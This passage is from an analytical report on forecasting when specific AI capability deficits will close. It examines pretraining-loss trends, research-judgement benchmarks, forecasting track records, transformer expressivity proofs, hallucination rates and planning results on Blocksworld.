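A third general measure, *pretraining loss*, does not use benchmarks. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining but before any reinforcement learning. Developers often express it as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which covers models since GPT-3.5 and uses text from OpenAI's codebase.

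Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to 13 of these models for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The annual improvement in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%.

There are several competing explanations for the curve's shape. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Toby Ord's concern that it is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used a small sample of text. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. On that account, the steep section of the curve should end once OpenAI has used up this backlog.

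If progress doubles in speed for six months and then returns to normal, every later milestone arrives six months early, but if it stays doubled, a milestone six years away arrives in three. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* similarly argues that if the earlier acceleration in METR's trend came from reinforcement learning catching up with pre-training, it moves the long-run trend forward once, by less than a year. Less than a year of data from one company is too little to distinguish a backlog from a lasting change, so a forecaster should put some weight on both.

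### From a general trend to a particular deficit

Models with similar pretraining loss can differ greatly in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. That 22-point difference equals more than a year and a half of progress at the index's recent rate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent predictor of how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds.

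The broad capability indices show no change to match the steep fall in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use extra output when they answer. If three general measures disagree about whether 2026 brought a break in the trend, none of them is much help in predicting when one particular deficit will close.

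An index also averages over abilities that improve at different speeds. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on other measures but none on one based on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning coding. The test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions. Critics tend to name deficits for which developers have no good training signal, so named deficits are probably more like WeirdML than like the average benchmark.

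A forecaster can use a likelihood ratio to express how weak this evidence is. Suppose the chance of closure within three years starts at 40%, and fast general progress is 1.3 times as likely if the deficit is going to close as if it is not. Seeing fast progress then raises the chance to 46%. A rise in score from 20% to 50% on a good test of the deficit itself might be five times as likely if the deficit is going to close, which would raise the chance from 40% to 77%. Both ratios are invented, but the second should nearly always be much larger.

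### An abrupt closure and a flat line

The deficit on obfuscated Blocksworld puzzles closed with almost no warning. With o1-preview, the best score without a worked example jumped from under 1% to 52.8%, so the odds of success rose about 130-fold. If the odds had quadrupled each year, that rise would have taken three and a half years.

Part of the jump may come from compounding, because a plan counts only if every move is right. For a ten-move plan, raising reliability from 70% to 94% per move raises success from 3% to 54%. But OpenAI had also trained the model in a new way, which no extrapolation from its predecessors would have included. The flat line at zero showed only that the methods of the time were not working.

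The ability to judge research proposals has followed the opposite pattern so far. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether a model can pick which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and the researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. The test's 92 pairs come from judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence. People agree with the answers an estimated 77% of the time, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, picked correctly 60% of the time.

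Guessing scores 50%, so the model was 20% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and people were 54% of the way. Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models in November 2026. Two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. Astra was roughly tied for first place on the Epoch index at the time, so its general ability did not predict this result. Hong's results on real work support the same conclusion.

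The decline in scores could easily be noise, so it does not prove that models are getting worse at judging research. With only 92 pairs, the 95% interval around a score of 60% runs from about 50% to 70%. Three months is also a short time. The results are good evidence that no large improvement occurred, but they give almost no information about the slope. A forecaster is better off starting from the rate at which past deficits were fixed, about 11% a year, than from a trend line fitted to these scores. The test itself is also limited, because a model that judged proposals better than the researchers would still lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

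*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a different test of research judgement, shows rapid progress. It gave models eight open-ended research problems and had them design experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. It measured how much computing a model needed to match an expert's result. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing, though the 95% interval for its advantage ran from 1.15 to 4.37 times.

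On that measure, the leading models' advantage had been doubling every 3 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before then. When Sherburn scored the same runs by final performance, the acceleration disappeared. Taste in experiments is improving much faster than taste in proposals, possibly because experiments return results that a model can learn from, while nobody finds out for months or years whether a proposal was worth funding. Naming "research taste" as a deficit without choosing a test is therefore risky, since the odds of a fix depend on which kind is tested.

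### When larger models do worse

A score below chance can mean that a model is reliably following the wrong rule, which has happened before. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that began in 2022, collected 11 tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. One task asked for a well-known saying with an unfamiliar last word, but larger models were more likely to recite the usual ending.

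Jason Wei and colleagues then tested models trained with five times as much computing power as those in the contest (*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, 2022). Performance kept falling on only four of the 11 tasks. It fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. A likely explanation is that a medium-sized model is capable enough to learn the tempting wrong task but not to identify it as wrong.

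The contest chose tasks because performance on them was falling, so some would have recovered by chance on retesting. Even so, a downward trend in 2022 was a poor reason to expect a deficit to last. Performance on four tasks kept falling, however, which is a reason not to assume that every decline will reverse.

### Adding the time to cross the remaining gaps

A benchmark may saturate before AI systems have the ability that people care about. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research, proposed a way to estimate when that ability will arrive. His method is to predict when systems will saturate the best available benchmark, list the gaps between that benchmark and the real outcome, estimate how long each gap will take to close, and add those times to the predicted saturation date.

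Lifland used RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, as the starting point for forecasting AI that makes algorithmic progress about five times as fast. In early 2025 he gave roughly even odds that systems would saturate RE-Bench by the end of that year. The gaps between saturating it and reaching that speedup included longer tasks, slower or vaguer feedback, large codebases and the need to be cheaper or faster than people. He also allowed for gaps nobody had thought of. He estimated how long the gaps would take to cross at the 2024 pace of progress, then adjusted for growth in computing power and help from AI itself. He considered it plausible that systems would cross all of them by the end of 2028.

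The method requires forecasters to list what a passed test leaves out, but the total time depends on whether the gaps close one after another. Suppose saturation is a year away and four gaps will then take 4, 6, 8 and 9 months to close. Closing them in sequence takes 27 months, for a total of 39. If the same model improvements work on all four at once, the last gap closes 9 months after saturation, for a total of 21. Most real cases probably fall somewhere in between, in which case adding the times gives a date that is too late.

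Critics have argued that the method errs in the other direction, giving crossing times that are too short because they are based on past benchmarks. On this view, developers can quickly improve anything they can measure, but a gap is by definition something they do not yet measure well. TASTE and METR's judgement tasks support this objection. TasteVal counts against it, since research judgement improved quickly once someone found a way to score part of it. Another objection is that RE-Bench involves improving known methods, so if the outcome requires a new paradigm, systems could cross every listed gap and still not produce it.

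*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) criticizes the curves behind the forecast. One version assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the doubling times (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ...) add up to 40 months. The horizon then becomes infinite after 40 months whether it starts at one second or one day, so the predicted date depends almost entirely on the assumption and very little on the data. The scenario's forecasters could reply that horizons might grow faster than exponentially, since someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one. That is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't support any particular date.

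### How forecasters have done

Forecasting tournaments provide the best record because participants have to commit to numbers. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict what AI scores on four benchmarks would be in June 2022, and he published the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects.

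| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered by an attacker | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The typical error across the four was about one unit in log-odds, the source of the margin in the earlier worked example. Nearly all of that error comes from MATH, where the forecasters missed by almost two units. They were slightly too optimistic about altered images, a deficit in adversarial robustness that is still open.

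The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 and reviewed it in 2025. Its participants included AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects. Superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance to the MATH score that AI systems reached by June 2025 and 7.2% to the MMLU score, while specialists had given 21.4% and 25%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters' general skill did not make up for knowing less about the field.

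Some predictions for 2025 were too optimistic. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought very fast progress might bring an eight-hour time horizon by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. A commenter on tdo's thread noted that the path in *AI 2027* required a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, by the end of August, when the best score was about 75%. The 90% forecast on the image bet for 2023 was also too optimistic.

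In 2026 the error was again an underestimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a prediction from 14 January about METR's software tasks. The best horizon was then about five hours, and the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and chose a median of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so more than half of the doublings Cotra had expected for the whole year took under two months. In March, Cotra's new guess for December was over 100 hours.

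A single estimate was weak grounds for such a large revision, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra relied more on two other pieces of evidence. The model had succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and agents had completed some very precisely specified programming projects that would take people weeks. The test's ceiling also means METR could not have used the original tasks to check a forecast of 100 hours.

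Forecasters have underestimated scores on tests with clear right answers more often than they have overestimated them, particularly over several years. Their overestimates mostly involved short deadlines, strict judges or hostile inputs. A forecaster could reasonably raise the central estimate a little for a deficit measured by an automatically marked test on which scores are rising. If the deficit depends on human judgement or worst-case performance, the record supports widening the range but not raising the estimate.

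## What theory, tools and extra thinking time can show

Some critics base their claim that a deficit will persist on how language models work rather than on test scores. They argue that something in the design makes the ability impossible, so any rising trend must stop short of it. A sound argument of this kind should outweigh a trend line, and a few are mathematical proofs.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

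A transformer has a fixed number of layers and uses each one once to produce a token. It can process the whole input in parallel within a layer, but each layer needs the previous layer's output. A longer input therefore means more work per layer but no more sequential steps.

Suppose a model must work out the final order of five numbered cups from a list of swaps, such as "swap the second and fourth cups". A person would update the order after every swap. A model with enough layers can handle a short list in one pass, but no model can handle lists of every length this way, whatever its weights. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs of this limit. The limit applies to some other processes that move between a fixed number of states, though one-pass transformers can handle many simpler ones. The proofs place one-pass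 transformers in a class called TC⁰, which roughly contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. They also rely on a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems need.

The limit is less strict if the model writes out intermediate steps (a chain of thought), because it reads its own tokens back as input. It can write down the order of the cups after each swap and continue from there. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps for an input of n tokens.

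| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at most |
| About n | Any problem that needs a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Their proof shows how to choose weights so that each written token carries out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) states that a transformer with unlimited steps can simulate any Turing machine. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports experiments that fit the theory, in which writing out steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks like the cup problem, especially for networks with few layers.

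We can't conclude much about a particular benchmark from either the limit or the positive result that removes it. The limit concerns inputs of unlimited length, but every benchmark has a longest question, which a deep enough network might handle in one pass. The positive result assumes an idealised form of attention (the mechanism that lets a transformer draw on earlier tokens) and a slightly modified design. Merrill and Sabharwal also think a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical for a large model.

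The positive result also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, the June 2024 essay by eggsyntax, makes this point. The theorem means that nobody can dismiss general reasoning in language models as impossible, but a model trained to predict text may still not learn it. Almost a year after Merrill and Sabharwal published their proof in October 2023, the best language model without special reasoning training could still solve only 26 of 600 obfuscated Blocksworld puzzles.

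### How far a proof should move the estimate

An impossibility proof should lower the closure probability only as far as the forecast relied on the systems the proof covers. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that a model will close a deficit in a single pass within three years, and a 25% chance that a model will close it by writing out steps in that time. If the two are independent, the closure probability is 1 − 0.8 × 0.75, or 40%. A proof that a single pass can never be enough rules out the first route and lowers the closure probability from 40% to 25%.

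A proof that a transformer can do the task also has a limited effect on the estimate. Another forecaster might give a 20% chance that no transformer can ever do the task, and a 50% chance that the deficit will be fixed by the date if one can. The overall estimate is also 40%. The proof raises it only to 50%, because the remaining doubt is about training, which the proof doesn't address.

A proof can justify an estimate near zero only if it covers the complete system, including its written steps, tools and repeated attempts, and applies to problems of the size that the standard requires. Few proofs can do this. A transformer with unlimited steps can compute whatever any computer can, so theory permanently rules out only the tasks that no program can do. Proofs about how much computation a task needs are more promising for sceptics. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* mentions lower bounds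 on the number of written steps that various problems need, and such a bound could keep a deficit open if the standard tightly limits computing.

### Hallucination and the option of declining

Researchers have also proved that hallucination is unavoidable under certain definitions. Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli published one such proof in 2024. In simplified form, it numbers all possible models and all questions, then constructs a world in which the true answer to each question differs from the output of the model with the same number. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. In 2023 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala gave a statistical argument about facts that may appear only once in the training text, such as an obscure person's birthday. If a model's probabilities match the statistics of that text, it will invent facts of this kind at a rate close to the share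 of them that appeared there only once.

Both proofs allow for a model that says it doesn't know. The first counts declining to answer as an error because it isn't the true answer. The second describes a model fresh from pre-training, whose behaviour developers can change afterwards. A program that declined every question would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. The practical issue is how often models decline when they should, and how many correct answers they lose by declining.

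Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of this from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 hard factual questions on 42 topics. Models get no tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The *hallucination rate* is:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions declined)

A rate of 59% therefore means that when a model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time and otherwise declined or was partly right. It doesn't mean that 59% of all the model's answers are false.

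GPT-6.2 Astra had that rate in November 2026, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) had reported 15% for Argon on an older set of questions.

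| Model and month | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 63% | 51% | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September | 50% | 15% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October | 58% | 11% | 5% |

The last column follows from the other two. Argon's rate probably fell between September and October because the questions changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed the easiest and the public questions, added new ones and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong. A forecast about this rate should therefore name the version of the test.

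More capable models don't necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra scores five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the company's general index, but its hallucination rate is nine points higher. In 2025 GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, while the small Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly and had a rate of 26%. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Kalai and others blame benchmarks that reward guessing, since a wrong answer usually scores no worse than a blank. If that is right, developers can reduce hallucination by changing what they reward, and the large differences between companies suggest that some have already done so.

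Suppose the deficit counted as fixed once a model had a hallucination rate below 10% and answered at least half of the questions correctly. In October 2026, Argon missed the accuracy requirement by two points and Carbon slightly exceeded the hallucination limit. Every other model tested had a higher hallucination rate than either. With results this close, a model could easily meet the standard within a year, whatever the theorems imply, though a standard that allowed no false statements might never be met.

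### Blocksworld before and after o1

The argument that language models cannot plan was informal. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, by Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati, describes ordinary language models as approximate retrievers, which find text that resembles the question instead of working through it. That would explain why the models did much better on plain Blocksworld, which appears in many textbooks, than on disguised versions of the same puzzles.

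| Puzzles | Worked example? | Best earlier model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 62.6% (LLaMA 3.1 405B) | 97.8% |
| Plain | Yes | 57.6% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Not reported |
| Obfuscated | No | 0.8% (LLaMA 3.1 405B) | 52.8% |
| Obfuscated | Yes | 4.3% (GPT-4) | 41.6% |

Earlier models, when given an example, scored 57.6% on the plain puzzles and 4.3% on the obfuscated ones. People often compare these scores with o1-preview's 97.8% and 52.8%, which it got without an example. When no model gets an example, o1-preview's advantage is smaller on the plain puzzles and larger on the obfuscated ones.

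Most of the deficit on the obfuscated problems was apparently real rather than an artefact of their wording. In these problems, for instance, one object "craves" another or the model can "feast" an object, and eggsyntax complained that such phrases are unnatural in English. But GPT-4 still solved only 10% when Valmeekam and colleagues included a key for translating the terms back into blocks.

Valmeekam and colleagues called o1-preview's results a "quantum improvement" but had several reservations:

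- On 110 larger plain puzzles, which needed at least 20 moves, o1-preview solved only 23.6%.
- With a new disguise made of random strings, it solved 37.3%.
- When the goal was impossible, it recognised this in 27% of the plain puzzles and produced a full, necessarily wrong plan in 54%.
- A hundred puzzles cost $42.12, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all the puzzles on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each, with a guarantee that its plans were correct.

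Results from newer models largely answer the first two. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks in eight planning domains, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

| System | Plain tasks solved | Obfuscated tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
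| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Memory of similar puzzles may still help. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld and three other domains despite the disguise. But it never recognised the other four, and in those it lost only seven of the 141 tasks it had solved in plain form.

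Finding the shortest plan is harder than finding any plan. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, report that Gemini 3 Pro produced shortest-possible plans for some puzzles that required collecting more than 100 blocks from different towers. When they rewrote the puzzles as abstract graphs, it began to fail at around 90 blocks and failed consistently beyond 150. Across that set of puzzles, it found a valid plan about 58% of the time and a shortest plan 21% of the time. Most of its valid plans were therefore longer than necessary, so the paper's description of the model as following the optimum almost perfectly seems too generous.

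The other reservations have held up better. Neither newer paper tests impossible goals. Corrêa and colleagues say that language models still use orders of magnitude more energy than conventional planners, and a model still can't guarantee that its plan is correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 of 45 tasks about coordinating rovers, while the weakest of the three conventional planners solved 28. So the planning deficit has closed if the standard is solving unfamiliar puzzles about as often as specialised software does, but not if the standard includes guarantees or comparable energy use.

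### eggsyntax's forecasts

In the June 2024 essay, eggsyntax concluded that if the apparent limit on general reasoning was real and neither scaling nor scaffolding could overcome it, dangerous AGI was at least one significant breakthrough away.

The evidence that the limit was real came from Blocksworld, the ARC puzzles and a set of scheduling problems. The scheduling problems almost immediately turned out to be flawed. A commenter found one about a 14-day trip that required five days in Bucharest, four in London and seven in Reykjavik, which adds up to 16 unless travel days count twice. The solution to another relied on a travel time that wasn't in the question.

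The essay also made five forecasts, and eggsyntax revised all of them in November 2024 in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*, after o1-preview's results.

| Forecast | June 2024 | November 2024 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models keep improving on Blocksworld and ARC as they scale | 75% | 100% | Yes |
| A language model alone reaches 85% on ARC before a hybrid system does | 10% | 20% | Yes, if cost doesn't matter |
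| The next generation (GPT-5, Claude 4) can reach 85% with Python and a simple loop | 60% | 75% | Almost certainly yes |
| The generation after that (GPT-6, Claude 5) can do so | 75% | 90% | Almost certainly yes |
| Current designs, with tools, improve enough to do original AI research | 65% | 80% | Probably yes |

Scoring these forecasts takes some judgement. o3 passed 85% on ARC in December 2024, a month after the revision, but only by exceeding the official cost limit. The third and fourth forecasts look correct because this happened before GPT-5 existed. eggsyntax admitted that the last question had no clear test. Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 can design experiments as good as an expert's, which favours "yes", though METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful.

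A Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. If all five outcomes are "yes", the June forecasts score 0.24, barely better than that. If the second is "no" because of the cost limit, they score 0.08. The four forecasts still open in November score 0.19 and 0.04 respectively. Because the forecasts are so closely related, these scores are weak evidence of eggsyntax's general skill. The mistake was mainly in the second forecast, which gave a language model on its own only a 10% chance of beating the hybrids and accounts for most of the 0.24.

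The third forecast was right that the next generation would pass 85%, but it attributed the gain to scaffolding, whereas o3 got there through training and a great deal of computing. The essay covered only scaling and scaffolding, and a new training method removed much of the limit within three months. A forecaster should also ask about new training methods before concluding that a deficit needs a breakthrough.

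In *General Reasoning in LLMs*, a later summary, eggsyntax considers the question settled and sees no fundamental limit in the design. The summary gives an 85% chance that language models will contribute meaningfully to AI research and an 80% chance that they will reach AGI, if progress continues as expected. These figures have no dates, so they can't serve as closure probabilities.

### How much scaffolding adds

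The weak agents of 2023, such as AutoGPT, showed that putting a language model in a loop doesn't make it a good planner. A commenter on eggsyntax's November essay suggested that models trained on ordinary text had seen few examples of the step-by-step thinking the loop required, because people rarely write down every step of their thinking, even in textbooks.

Scaffolding worked much better when it included a reliable check. In one setup, a language model proposes a plan, a program tests it and reports any errors, and the model tries again. Valmeekam and colleagues report that, before o1 appeared, this loop had solved 82% of a subset of the plain Blocksworld puzzles, while the best model alone solved 62.6% of the full set. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up, found that the loop also improved o1's results, and argued that a cheaper model in a loop may sometimes match o1 for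 much less money.

A loop like this can only improve results on tasks that the model already solves some of the time. If a model solves a puzzle with probability p on each try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With five tries, a model that succeeds 35% of the time reaches 88%, one that succeeds 4% of the time reaches 18%, and one that never succeeds stays at zero. Real gains are smaller, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same puzzles. The method also needs a way to recognise correct answers, which is easy to build for block puzzles and hard for research proposals.

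Tom Davidson and three colleagues compared many such improvements in a 2023 review, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It covered tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning (extra training on a small amount of new data). They estimated how much more computing the original training would have needed to match the gain from each one. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computing, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Those figures come from benchmarks that suited each method, so a forecaster shouldn't expect a gain that large on an arbitrary deficit.

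The evidence on whether newer models need less scaffolding is mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, without tools, solved planning tasks far harder than those for which earlier models needed a checking loop. Users also no longer have to tell reasoning models to write out their steps. But GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. Developers seem able to train a useful habit into a model, which makes the scaffolding for that habit redundant. Training can't so easily replace scaffolding that supplies something from outside the model, such as a record of earlier work or an independent check. A proper test would require running the same scaffolding on several generations of models.

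If existing scaffolding already closes a deficit under the chosen standard, no forecast is needed. If scaffolding raises a score from 5% to 40%, better scaffolding or a slightly better model may be enough to close the deficit. A score that stays at zero with every scaffold suggests that the model needs new training, but it doesn't show how long that will take.

### Which route deserves credit for o1

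OpenAI has not published the details of o1. Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that it started from a modified GPT-4o, that it learned through reinforcement learning which reasoning steps tend to lead to correct answers, and that it could use more computation on harder questions. If so, the possible sources of its gains are the base model, the new training and the extra thinking time.

Larger base models probably contributed little to o1-preview's advantage. GPT-4o solved 35.5% of the plain puzzles and, without an example, none of the obfuscated ones, so the advantage must come mostly from what OpenAI added. Results for the smaller o1-mini support this. It solved 56.6% of the plain puzzles, fewer than LLaMA 3.1 405B, but 19.1% of the obfuscated ones, compared with LLaMA's 0.8%. The model still mattered, since o1-preview did far better than o1-mini on both kinds of puzzle.

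This doesn't show that larger base models would have failed. Another commenter on the November essay pointed out that developers had been training models at about the scale of GPT-4 for two years, and that the computers needed to train a much larger model became available only in the second half of 2024. The flat scores on obfuscated puzzles were therefore weak evidence against scaling.

It is harder to separate the effect of training from that of thinking time. Valmeekam and colleagues cite evidence that telling earlier models to write out their steps gave unreliable gains that faded on larger problems, so extra time was not enough without the new training. But o1-preview, which had that training, also used a lot of time, averaging 40 seconds on a plain puzzle and 83 on an obfuscated one. The number of reasoning tokens levelled off on the harder puzzles, which suggests that OpenAI had capped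 it and that a higher cap might have raised the score. Most plausibly, training made the extra time useful. Corrêa and colleagues similarly think that training for reasoning probably explains GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1.

A fair comparison would give GPT-4o the same budget as o1-preview, which cost about 65 times as much per puzzle at published prices. With an example, GPT-4o solved 5 of the 600 obfuscated puzzles. If it had the same small chance on every puzzle and its tries were independent, 65 tries with a perfect checker would solve about 42%, almost exactly what o1-preview scored with an example. The true figure would almost certainly be much lower, because GPT-4o probably had some chance on a few puzzles and none on the rest. Unless someone runs the experiment, nobody can say how much of o1-preview's advantage on these puzzles would remain if GPT-4o had the same budget.

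## How much new research a deficit needs

The odds that a deficit will be fixed by a given date depend on how large an advance the fix needs. Laboratories make small improvements every month, advances like OpenAI's first reasoning models (the o1 series) every few years, and larger ones much more rarely. The o1 models took more new research than another round of scaling, but far less than a new kind of neural network would.

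Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, distinguish three sizes of research advance. *Business-as-usual research* improves systems bit by bit with known methods. A *standard breakthrough* is about as large as the advance behind the reasoning models of 2024. A *paradigm shift* reshapes the whole field, as the pretrained transformer did. The first two count as modest research.

A forecaster rarely knows how large an advance a deficit needs. They can still estimate the odds of a fix by assigning a probability to each size, multiplying it by the chance that an advance of that size will fix the deficit by the date, and adding the results.

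| Advance needed | Chance of a fix within three years | Optimist's weight | Sceptic's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business-as-usual research | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| Standard breakthrough | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Paradigm shift | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| **Closure probability** | | **46%** | **26%** |

The weights and the 80% are invented. The 10% is the lower of the two earlier estimates for another advance as large as the transformer. The 40% for standard breakthroughs is based on the two landmarks that Astral Codex Ten lists since the transformer: chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and models that reason at length in 2024. Two in nine years implies a 49% chance of at least one in any three years. Lowering that to 40% allows only slightly for the chance that the next breakthrough fixes something else, so it suits a deficit that many laboratories are working on.

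### The gaps behind GPT-5's 57%

Khoja helped write a definition of AGI that compares a system with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Khoja and Hiscott then considered what it would take to close each main gap.

| Gap | Evidence they give | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | On part of the SPACE benchmark, GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 70.8% and people 88.9% | Trend |
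| Visual and auditory working memory | On MindCube, a test of spatial memory, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 59.7% | Trend |
| Speed | Systems of a given ability get much faster and cheaper every year | Trend, without figures |
| Hallucination | GPT-5 hallucinated on over 30% of SimpleQA questions, and Claude models did so far less often | Comparison of developers |
| Audio | A startup, Sesame AI, had better voice models than the largest companies | Comparison of developers |
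| Reasoning about new problems | On a visual IQ test, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when the puzzles came as text | Comparison of formats |
| World modelling | On IntPhys 2, which asks whether a video is physically plausible, the best models barely beat chance | Judgement |
| Continual learning | Both models scored zero, but company leaders describe ideas close to existing methods | Judgement |

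Khoja and Hiscott expect business-as-usual research to be enough for every gap except continual learning, which they think needs a standard breakthrough. Khoja alone gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. When AI Frontiers later reposted their essay, Khoja wrote that the latest models had increased his confidence in this forecast.

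Khoja's forecast is bolder than it may look. A model with no points for continual learning can't score above 90%, so the forecast implies at least a 50% chance that continual learning will be mostly fixed by the end of 2028. If each of the other six abilities with large gaps had an independent 95% chance of catching up by then, continual learning would need a 68% chance to match the forecast. Khoja's dates also imply a hazard rate of about 22% a year until the end of 2028 and 46% a year afterwards. Past AI deficits closed at about 11% a year, and Khoja's forecast requires several to close.

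### Which placements have good support

A forecaster can extrapolate from the numbers behind two of the placements. The visual reasoning scores rose by 1.13 in log-odds in the 15 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5. At that pace, models would match the human average around December 2026. The MindCube scores rose more slowly and would reach 90% in spring 2028 if that trend continued.

Two scores are too few to estimate the likely error, though. Each trend also includes a standard breakthrough, because OpenAI released its first reasoning models after GPT-4o and before GPT-5. The gains are therefore good evidence that the gaps can close, but not that business-as-usual research alone will close them.

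Comparisons between developers are more convincing. If one company's models hallucinate much less than another's, the second company can probably catch up without a discovery. Hallucination rates varied widely among leading models in late 2026, which supports classing hallucination as a deficit that can be reduced without one. Sesame AI's lead in audio similarly suggests that the large companies had neglected it.

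The comparison of text with images shows that scores on visual puzzles understate how well models reason. Khoja and Hiscott also cite an engineer who enlarged ARC puzzles without changing their logic and found that models did much worse. Both results suggest that the problem is perception rather than reasoning, but neither shows that perception is easy to fix.

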